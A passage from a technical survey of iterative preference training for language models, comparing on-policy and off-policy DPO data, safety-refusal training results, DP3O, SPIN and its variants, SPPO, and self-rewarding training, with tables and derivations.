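| Llama-3-8B after SFT | UltraFeedback's | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
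| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Its own | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

DPO added more points in the two runs on regenerated answers, but those runs also started from better models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new answers. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, separately on each kind of data, with PairRM's labels both times. Its win rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7% with UltraFeedback's answers and to 34.0% with its own, about three times the gain from the same number of pairs.

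The choice of ranker matters here, as it does in the full loop. Meng and colleagues report much better results after replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With ArmoRM's rankings and the SimPO loss, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers.

### Mixing in other models' answers

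A rebuilt dataset can also include answers from other models. For Tülu 3, a family of open models from late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI combined answers from its own SFT models with answers from a pool of other models, and GPT-4o rated them all.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* measures the effect of having the model write some of the rejected answers itself. The experiment started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used UltraFeedback prompts. With high-quality chosen answers, the length-controlled win rate was 34.5% when none of the data was on-policy, 39.4% when 10% was, and 39.2% when 20% was. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose by about one point, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two. With low-quality chosen answers, the same additions raised the win rate only from 25.8% to between 27% and 28%.

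A small share of the model's own answers was therefore enough to help, provided the chosen answers were good. The experiment did not test shares above 20%. The paper cites the Tülu 3 report, among others, as a warning that relying too heavily on on-policy answers can make training unstable.

### When a model's own answers are the better source

Llama-3-8B-Instruct turned out to be a favourable case. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison over two rounds on two weaker models, Zephyr's SFT model and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. They first fine-tuned Phi-2 on the same public chats. Each round used either UltraFeedback's original pairs or two new answers per prompt from the current model. PairRM labelled the new pairs and relabelled the original ones, so both sets were ranked by the same preferences.

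| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own answers | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own answers | Own answers | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

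Llama-3 always did better with its own answers, and Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback's. For Zephyr, the better source changed after the first round. In that round, UltraFeedback's answers helped it more than twice as much as its own did. After a first round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points, while another pass over UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Zephyr reached 33.3% with UltraFeedback followed by its own answers, compared with 19.2% using its own answers in both rounds.

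Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes a good answer, so comparing its answers reveals little about what a good one looks like. It learns more from a varied set of answers by other models. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes fairly good answers and learns more from high-quality pairs close to its own best answers.

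They also propose a test for deciding which source to use:

1. Have the current model write two answers to each of about 2,000 held-out prompts.
2. Take the two answers that the dataset already contains for each prompt.
3. Let the ranker compare each of the model's answers with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the model's answers win more than half of all comparisons, train on its own answers. Otherwise, train on the dataset's.

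The test costs about 3% as much as one epoch of DPO on the full dataset. Llama-3's answers won between 62% and 69% of comparisons at every point, and Phi-2's won between 23% and 25%. Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66% after a round on UltraFeedback, which matches the switch in the table. (One caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's share of wins, but the reported values fit the algorithm and the training results only as the model's share.)

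The test failed once, after Zephyr had trained on its own answers. Zephyr's share of wins was 58%, yet UltraFeedback's answers helped it more in the next round. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's answers. A GPT-4 judge, correcting for length, preferred them to UltraFeedback's only 46% of the time. The ranker's mistakes can therefore make the test wrong. On two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test identified the better source in all six comparisons, bringing its total to 14 correct out of 15. But several of those six differences were below one percentage point, which means little on a benchmark with 805 prompts.

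Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends as much on the dataset and the ranker as on the model, although the word "stage" suggests a property of the model alone. In effect, the test measures whether the ranker ranks the model's current answers above those in the dataset. UltraFeedback's answers date from 2023, so a newer model is more likely to pass.

The design may also have put the model's own answers at a disadvantage, because two samples from one model tend to be similar. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of five differ by 2.3. Meng and colleagues used five answers with the same model, prompts and ranker, and DPO improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14.3 points rather than 9.5. They also tuned their settings more thoroughly, so the number of samples may explain only part of the difference.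 Nobody has checked whether Zephyr would have done better with its own answers in the first round if it had written five.

### Answer quality or answer origin?

Regenerating a dataset changes both who wrote the answers and how good they are. To separate these effects, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These answers were better than UltraFeedback's, since the GPT-4 judge preferred a random one to UltraFeedback's chosen answer 59% of the time. But they were also less varied, because both answers in each pair came from one model.

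In the first round, training on Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own (5.6) and much less than training on UltraFeedback's (12.7). Variety evidently mattered more than quality at that point. When a round on UltraFeedback came first, Zephyr reached a length-corrected win rate of 29.3% with Llama-3's answers and 33.3% with its own. This four-point lead is evidence that on-policy answers have a benefit beyond their quality, but the raw win rates were almost identical, at 37.0% and 36.9%.

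*What Matters in Data for DPO?* puts more weight on the quality of the chosen answer. A large reward model sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers from best to worst. When the chosen answer was always the best, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. When the rejected answer was always the worst, improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In a further test that kept the chosen answers the same, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers added at most 1.4 points.

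The paper also analyses pairs in which the chosen answer comes from a fixed, high-quality source and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ on each pair stays close to one half, and the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_c}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_r\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

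The second expectation is zero, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta$ and the probabilities always add up to one. At this level of approximation, the rejected answers therefore contribute nothing on average, and DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. The next term in the expansion adds a KL penalty. In the matching experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8%. This is compatible with Zephyr's result, where DPO clearly beat SFT on the best answers, because other models had written Zephyr's rejected answers and so the second expectation was not zero.

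The paper concludes that on-policy answers may be less essential than people believe. Its figures partly contradict this. Having the model write a tenth of the data raised the win rate by 4.9 points, more than any change to the quality of the rejected answers did. The quality of the chosen answers also can't explain Zephyr's first round, in which Llama-3's better answers helped less than UltraFeedback's. One possible explanation is that quality matters most once the two answers in a pair differ enough, and that two samples from one model often don't.

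### Safety training

Where the answers come from seems to matter more when training a model to refuse harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each model the same SFT, then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only the source of the pairs.

They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 5. Under a second measure, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases. The table averages both measures over the six models, and lower is better.

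| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Success by GPT-4o's marks | Success by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original dataset, chosen by people | Own | 57% | 86% |
| From a larger open model | Own | 55% | 85% |
| From GPT-4o | Own | 54% | 77% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% | 63% |
| From the original dataset, chosen by people | From the original dataset | 26% | 74% |
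| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 36% |
| Best of own answers | Worst of own answers | 14% | 54% |

Training only on the model's own answers gave the safest results for all six models, as graded by GPT-4o. Pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own was among the worst options for safety, even though it seems like the clearest way to teach the model. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

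Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise who wrote an answer instead of what made it safe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, a linear classifier could separate them from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. When the model wrote both the chosen and rejected answers, the two groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly. The analysis above, in which DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen answers, does not rule this out, because it assumes small margins and newly written rejected answers, while these models trained for three epochs on a fixed set.

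It is less clear which superficial differences the models exploited. For the pairs with human-chosen answers, the success rate started at 51%. It was 49% when Wang and colleagues equalised the average length, 60% when they removed formatting marks and 53% when they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt, so none of these differences explains the problem.

The case for training on a model's own answers is also weaker than it appears from the GPT-4o scores. By the keyword measure, training on answers pooled from all eleven models worked at least as well for all six models, and much better on average. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can decline without using a stock phrase, but the advantage of own answers over a well-ranked pool still depends on which measure is used. By both measures, pairing another model's chosen answer with the model's own rejected one works badly in safety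 training.

### Distilling a preference model instead of resampling

Regenerating the dataset even once requires the model to write several answers to every prompt. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) proposes a way to get some of the benefit of iterative DPO without generating any answers. The three researchers began by asking why iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO even when its reward model learns from the same preference pairs, given that processing data through a model can't add information to it.

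Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward model is part of the explanation. With the same base model and data, a separate reward model identified the best and worst of several new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. It was also less prone to memorising noise. When they assigned the training labels at random, DPO learned them almost perfectly, while the reward model did no better than guessing.

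Their method, DP3O, passes the reward model's judgments to the policy as probabilities. It first trains a reward model on the existing pairs, then uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen answer in each pair is the better one. The policy trains towards a target $t$ that mixes this estimate with the original label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big],\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

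Here $p_\theta=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$ is the probability that DPO assigns to the recorded choice, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, which always pushes $p_\theta$ towards 1. If the reward model gives the recorded choice a 70% probability and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85, and training stops widening the gap between the implicit rewards once it reaches 1.73. Near-ties therefore have less influence, much as in NVIDIA's reward-aware loss.

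The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Each win rate below is an average over comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | New answers generated | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | None | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
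| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 8 per prompt | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO but closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. Resampling still helped, as using DP3O's soft targets inside the iterative loop raised the win rate to 74.3%. Resampling helped less when the loop ranked new answers with the policy's implicit reward instead of a separate model. The win rate was then 66.8%, little more than a third of the way from offline to iterative DPO.

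DP3O has a clearer advantage when the labels are unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of them, DP3O scored 59.6% and iterative DPO scored 54.4%. With 45% flipped, DP3O scored 39.9%. Iterative DPO scored 11.3%, because each of its rounds trained on more labels from a poor reward model.

The improvement was small on larger models. With UltraFeedback's original answers, DP3O achieved a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO. SimPO had reached 21.5% and 22.0% in the same setting without a reward model. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it normalises for length.

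DP3O still needs a separately trained preference model, which accounts for most of its extra time over DPO. That model must also be accurate, since its errors pass into the policy's targets. Zhang and colleagues suggest using preference models that need less compute, built on stored text embeddings or small trainable adapters. They also suggest varying $\alpha$ from pair to pair, so that the policy relies less on the preference model where it is unreliable.

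## Self-play fine-tuning against the model's earlier versions

The loops described so far all need a reward model or another judge to rank the model's answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no judge, only an SFT dataset in which every prompt comes with a target answer. In each round, the latest model writes one answer to each prompt. The dataset's answer is always treated as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, and training on these pairs produces the model for the next round. SPIN does not check that the dataset's answer is better, relying instead on the observation that a model's answers usually remain worse than the targets even after SFT.

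### From a two-player game to the loss

The name "self-play" comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which improved by playing against copies of themselves. In SPIN, the opponent is the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, which writes answers. The main player is the model in training, which tries to tell those answers from the dataset's. It gives each answer a score $f(x,y)$ and learns to score the dataset's answer $y$ above the opponent's answer $y'$:

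$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

A linear loss, $\ell(z)=-z$, would keep falling at the same rate as the gap widened, so the scores could diverge to infinity. The logistic loss used here flattens out once the gap is large.

The next opponent should write answers that the main player scores highly, without moving too far from the current one:

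$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so its solution has the same form, $\pi\propto\pi_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the main player to scores of the form $f=\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. With this choice, the model that best tells the answers apart is also the best next opponent. One network can then play both parts, and a single loss trains it:

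$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference. DPO assumes that its pairs record preferences, which a single round of training can fit, whereas a SPIN pair records only the source of each answer. SPIN needs new pairs each round because the model that generates the rejected answers has changed.

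### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN settles only when the model matches the data. Their theorem assumes that the loss is convex and decreasing, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the data distribution $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. It has two parts:

- If $\pi_t=p_{\mathrm{data}}$, then $\pi_t$ already minimises the loss for every $\lambda$, and another round changes nothing.
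- If $\pi_t\neq p_{\mathrm{data}}$, then for a suitable $\lambda$ some other model has a lower loss, and another round changes the model.

When the distributions match, any two answers are equally likely to appear in either order. For a convex loss, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, so no other model can do better than the current one. When they differ, consider jumping straight to $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the loss of that model starts at $\ell(0)$ and changes at the rate

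$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|p_{\mathrm{data}})\big]$$

which is negative. For a small enough $\lambda$, the data distribution therefore beats the current model. The condition on $\lambda$ is needed only because the theorem makes no assumption about intermediate models. If the network can also represent the distributions between $\pi_t$ and $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, the same argument works for any positive $\lambda$.

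For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also derive the exact result of a fully optimised round, a special case of the earlier formula for DPO's optimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose the data gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.2, and treat all other answers as a single alternative. With $\lambda=2$, the weights of the two options are $\sqrt{0.2\times0.6}=0.346$ and $\sqrt{0.8\times0.4}=0.566$. Dividing by their sum gives the answer a new probability of 0.38. A second round raises it to 0.49, and further rounds move it closer to 0.6.

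Measured in log-odds, each round multiplies the gap between model and data by $1-1/\lambda$. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 make this factor negative, so the model overshoots:

| $\lambda$ | Gap multiplied by | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | −9 | Above 0.9999999 | About $10^{-63}$ |

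When $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, the model swings around the target but still converges. At 0.5 it oscillates forever, and below 0.5 each swing is larger than the last. Chen and colleagues take their formula as confirmation that SPIN converges to the data, but this holds only for $\lambda$ above 0.5. In their experiments, they set $\lambda$ (called $\beta$, as in DPO) to 0.1 until the last round, when they raised it to 5.

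The experiments didn't produce the wild swings in the table's last row, most likely because no round came close to the optimum. Each round made only two passes over the data at a very low learning rate. The theorem therefore describes an idealised procedure and does little to explain the measured gains.

### Results on UltraChat

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr's SFT model, which had already been trained on UltraChat's 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 of those dialogues and used only the first prompt and reply from each. They ran four rounds, and from the second on they added the previous round's pairs, so each of those rounds used 100,000 pairs. They evaluated the models mainly on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics.

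| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | – |

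Two of the six tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, account for more than three quarters of the total gain. The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as the model approaching its limit. However, they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the last one, and both changes would shrink the gains even if the model were not near its limit.

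Unlike SPIN, another pass of SFT over UltraChat lowered the average, from 58.14 to 57.23. Training SPIN's first round for more epochs didn't match the second round, which suggests that the newly generated answers helped. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including less than six hours to generate answers.

SPIN overtook DPO on the leaderboard in its second round without any preference labels. But the leaderboard consists mostly of multiple-choice tests, whereas preference training mainly aims to improve conversation. On MT-Bench, SPIN's best score was below the 7.00 that Tunstall and colleagues reported after one pass of DPO, though their SFT model also started higher. Running DPO after SPIN added another 0.89 points to the leaderboard average, so preference labels still helped after SPIN.

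SPIN's target answers came from UltraChat, whose dialogues OpenAI's models generated, although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human-annotated data and say that SPIN needs no help from a stronger model. Each pair therefore contrasted a stronger model's answer with one from a 7-billion-parameter model, and part of the gain comes from imitating the stronger model.

In one of the paper's examples, the SFT model was asked how people in Southampton commute and gave precise percentages that it had probably invented. UltraChat's answer began with a disclaimer about not having current data, and after one round of SPIN the model's answer did too. The change was partly superficial, because after the third round the model answered a similar question about the town of Horsham with the same disclaimer, then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place from a supposed report by the accounting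 firm PwC.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of targets limits performance. SPIN also pairs another author's chosen answer with the model's own rejected one, a pairing that worked badly in the safety experiments described earlier. SPIN's loss rewards the model for telling the two authors apart, so the model may again learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good.

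### How SPIN differs from more supervised fine-tuning

A theorem by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, part of a wider study of why online training works, makes SPIN's advantage over SFT harder to explain. They consider a variant that uses the linear loss and samples its rejected answers from the current model at every update. Leaving out the constant $\lambda$, its expected gradient is

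$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model has no trainable weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The first term is the SFT gradient. The second is zero, for the same reason that the rejected answers cancelled in the earlier analysis of DPO. In reinforcement-learning terms, the second term gives every answer the same reward, so it favours none of them. On average, this variant of SPIN therefore makes the same updates as SFT, and sampling the rejected answers only adds noise.

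SPIN as Chen and colleagues ran it differs from this variant in two ways. It samples the rejected answers from the frozen model $\pi_t$, so the second term is zero only at the first update of a round. After that, the linear loss equals, up to constants,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which pulls the model towards the data and also pushes it away from its earlier version. SFT has no such push.

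The other difference is the logistic loss, which weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, as DPO does. All weights are equal at the start of a round, so the first step still points in the same direction as SFT on average. As training continues, rejected answers that the model has already made less likely tend to receive smaller weights. Because the weights then depend on the rejected answers, the second term no longer cancels, even if the answers are fresh. The theorem doesn't establish whether this weighting improves the model. Extra SFT failed in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that something beyond imitation helped SPIN, but the SFT run used all 200,000 dialogues and SPIN used 50,000 opening exchanges, so the data differed as well as the loss.

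### Unstable rounds and later variants

Later experiments found a smaller and less steady benefit. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on Mistral-7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) ran it on Zephyr's SFT model. Both papers used 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged scores over ten tests, though not the same ten. The table compares SPIN with the method each paper proposed, and scores are comparable only within a paper.

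| Project and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE*: SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *SPACE*: SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*: SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*: T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

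In both the Zephyr and Mistral experiments, SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined. The Zephyr experiment also contradicts the earlier finding that extra SFT is useless, since SFT on all 200,000 dialogues scored 42.01, above SPIN's best result. The Mistral experiment tests SPIN less directly because it started from a pretrained model, and SPIN is meant to follow SFT.

Both papers attribute the problem to the loss becoming constant. If the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's, the two halves of the loss cancel, and every model has the same loss. This is correct for identical pairs. If only the distributions match, it is true of the linear loss but not of the logistic loss, which still penalises any move away from the data. A 7-billion-parameter model is also unlikely to have matched its targets after three rounds. If these experiments kept $\lambda$ at 0.1, overshooting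 is another possible cause.

SPACE scores the two answers separately. With one generated answer per target, its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)+\log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

SPACE trains the model to classify each answer as real or generated, a technique called noise-contrastive estimation. This prevents a problem that the SPACE paper measured in SPIN: the dataset's answers became less likely during training, and the margin grew only because the generated answers' likelihood fell faster. SPACE's optimum is the data distribution. SPIN has the same optimum when $\lambda$ is 1, so part of SPACE's advantage may come from dropping a badly chosen coefficient. Generating three answers per prompt raised SPACE's first-round score from 50.18 to 51.25, but this gain had disappeared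 by the third round.

T-SPIN adds a third answer, $y_0$, from the model as it was before the first round:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term keeps rewarding progress since the start, even when the latest answers are close to the dataset's. Without it, the score after five rounds was 41.79 instead of 43.47. Like SimPO, T-SPIN drops the reference model. Wang and colleagues found that under SPIN's reference-based score, in nearly half of the examples the dataset's answer had a higher reward than the model's own answer, but the model was less likely to generate it.

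Almost all of T-SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits. Zephyr's IFEval score started at 2.76%, whereas the SPACE experiments recorded 23.63% for the Mistral model on which Zephyr is based. Such a large drop suggests a problem with the prompt format, and some of the gain may come from correcting it.

### Self-play as a game between policies

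Other researchers use "self-play" for a different game, in which two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the winner without a fixed set of correct answers. The judge is a general preference model, which gives the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$ without first scoring each one.

This matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C, one in the order ABC, one BCA and one CAB. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so no set of scores fits the majority's choices. The game still has a solution, called a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no rival can beat more than half of the time:

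$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer one third of the time.

General preference models may also be more accurate in practice. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a general preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same Llama-3-8B model and data. The preference model was 94.8% accurate on reasoning questions and the reward model 87.8%, with little difference elsewhere. The gap may exist because errors are easier to spot when two solutions are seen side by side, rather than because the preference model can represent cyclic preferences.

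Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the game into a training loop called SPPO. In each round, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge estimates how often each one beats the others. The ideal update makes an answer more likely according to its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\,\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}$$

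With a suitable step size $\eta$, the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$. This guarantee is weak for a run of a few rounds, and it applies to the average policy rather than the final model.

DPO cancels the normalising constant, whereas SPPO approximates its logarithm by $\eta/2$ and fits each answer separately with a squared loss:

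$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

An answer that wins half of its comparisons should keep the same probability, while one that wins 90% should gain $0.4\eta$ in log-probability. This sets a target for the chosen answer's probability, whereas DPO can let that probability fall.

Using UltraFeedback's prompts and PairRM as the judge, SPPO reached length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 28.5% from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 38.8% from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These scores show little clear advantage over DPO. Snorkel AI's loop reached 26.4% with a Mistral-7B-Instruct model and the same ranker, and Meng and colleagues reached 40.3% from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a single round of ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO beat iterative DPO on several other benchmarks, where iterative DPO tended to get worse as it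 optimised for PairRM's preferences.

*Nash learning from human feedback* is the general name for methods that seek this equilibrium. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) treats SPPO as a special case. Wu and colleagues describe another, Direct Nash Optimization. It is justified by game theory, but its practical version used the ordinary iterative DPO loss, with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4's own answers added to the training data.

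Ye and colleagues add KL penalties to the game to keep both players close to the initial model. They approximate the equilibrium with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to move the margin towards a fixed target. Three rounds with fresh answers and labels raised Zephyr's SFT model from 4.6% to 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. The two offline methods scored almost the same, which suggests that the loss mattered little on this test and that most of the gain came from the new data. However, the experiment can't show whether the game formulation itself contributed anything, because it lacks a matching run of iterative DPO.

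*S-SPPO* (2026) refines SPPO's targets by adjusting how far the win rate departs from one half, based on how similar the two answers are in meaning. It does this because PairRM-style judges can produce a clear winner between answers that mean nearly the same thing.

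## Self-rewarding training, where the model judges its own answers

SPIN needs no judge because its dataset supplies a target answer to every prompt. After an initial stage, self-rewarding training needs no target answers because the model scores its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced self-rewarding training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). It is iterative DPO, except that the policy scores the answers instead of a separate reward model. A frozen reward model can't improve during training, but the policy might get better at judging answers as it gets better at writing them.

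### Seed data and one round of training

Yuan and colleagues began with the base Llama 2 70B model and two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The first set contained 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers, and the second contained 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant includes rankings but no scores or reasons, so a model trained on the first set wrote these, and the researchers kept the examples whose scores matched the human order. They then used SFT on both sets to produce the starting model for self-rewarding training.

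Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer three times out of five, and the average became the answer's reward.
4. DPO trained the current model on the best and worst answers to each prompt, leaving out ties, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

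With the judging prompt, the model awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and writes a short justification before giving the score. Before any training on judging examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using an earlier prompt that described five quality levels to choose from.

The model labelled all 3,964 pairs in the first round and all 6,942 in the second, but the process still used help from people and another model. Human rankings filtered the judging examples, Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat on more than a million human annotations, and checkpoint comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2 determined when each training run should stop.

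### Results for the 70-billion-parameter model

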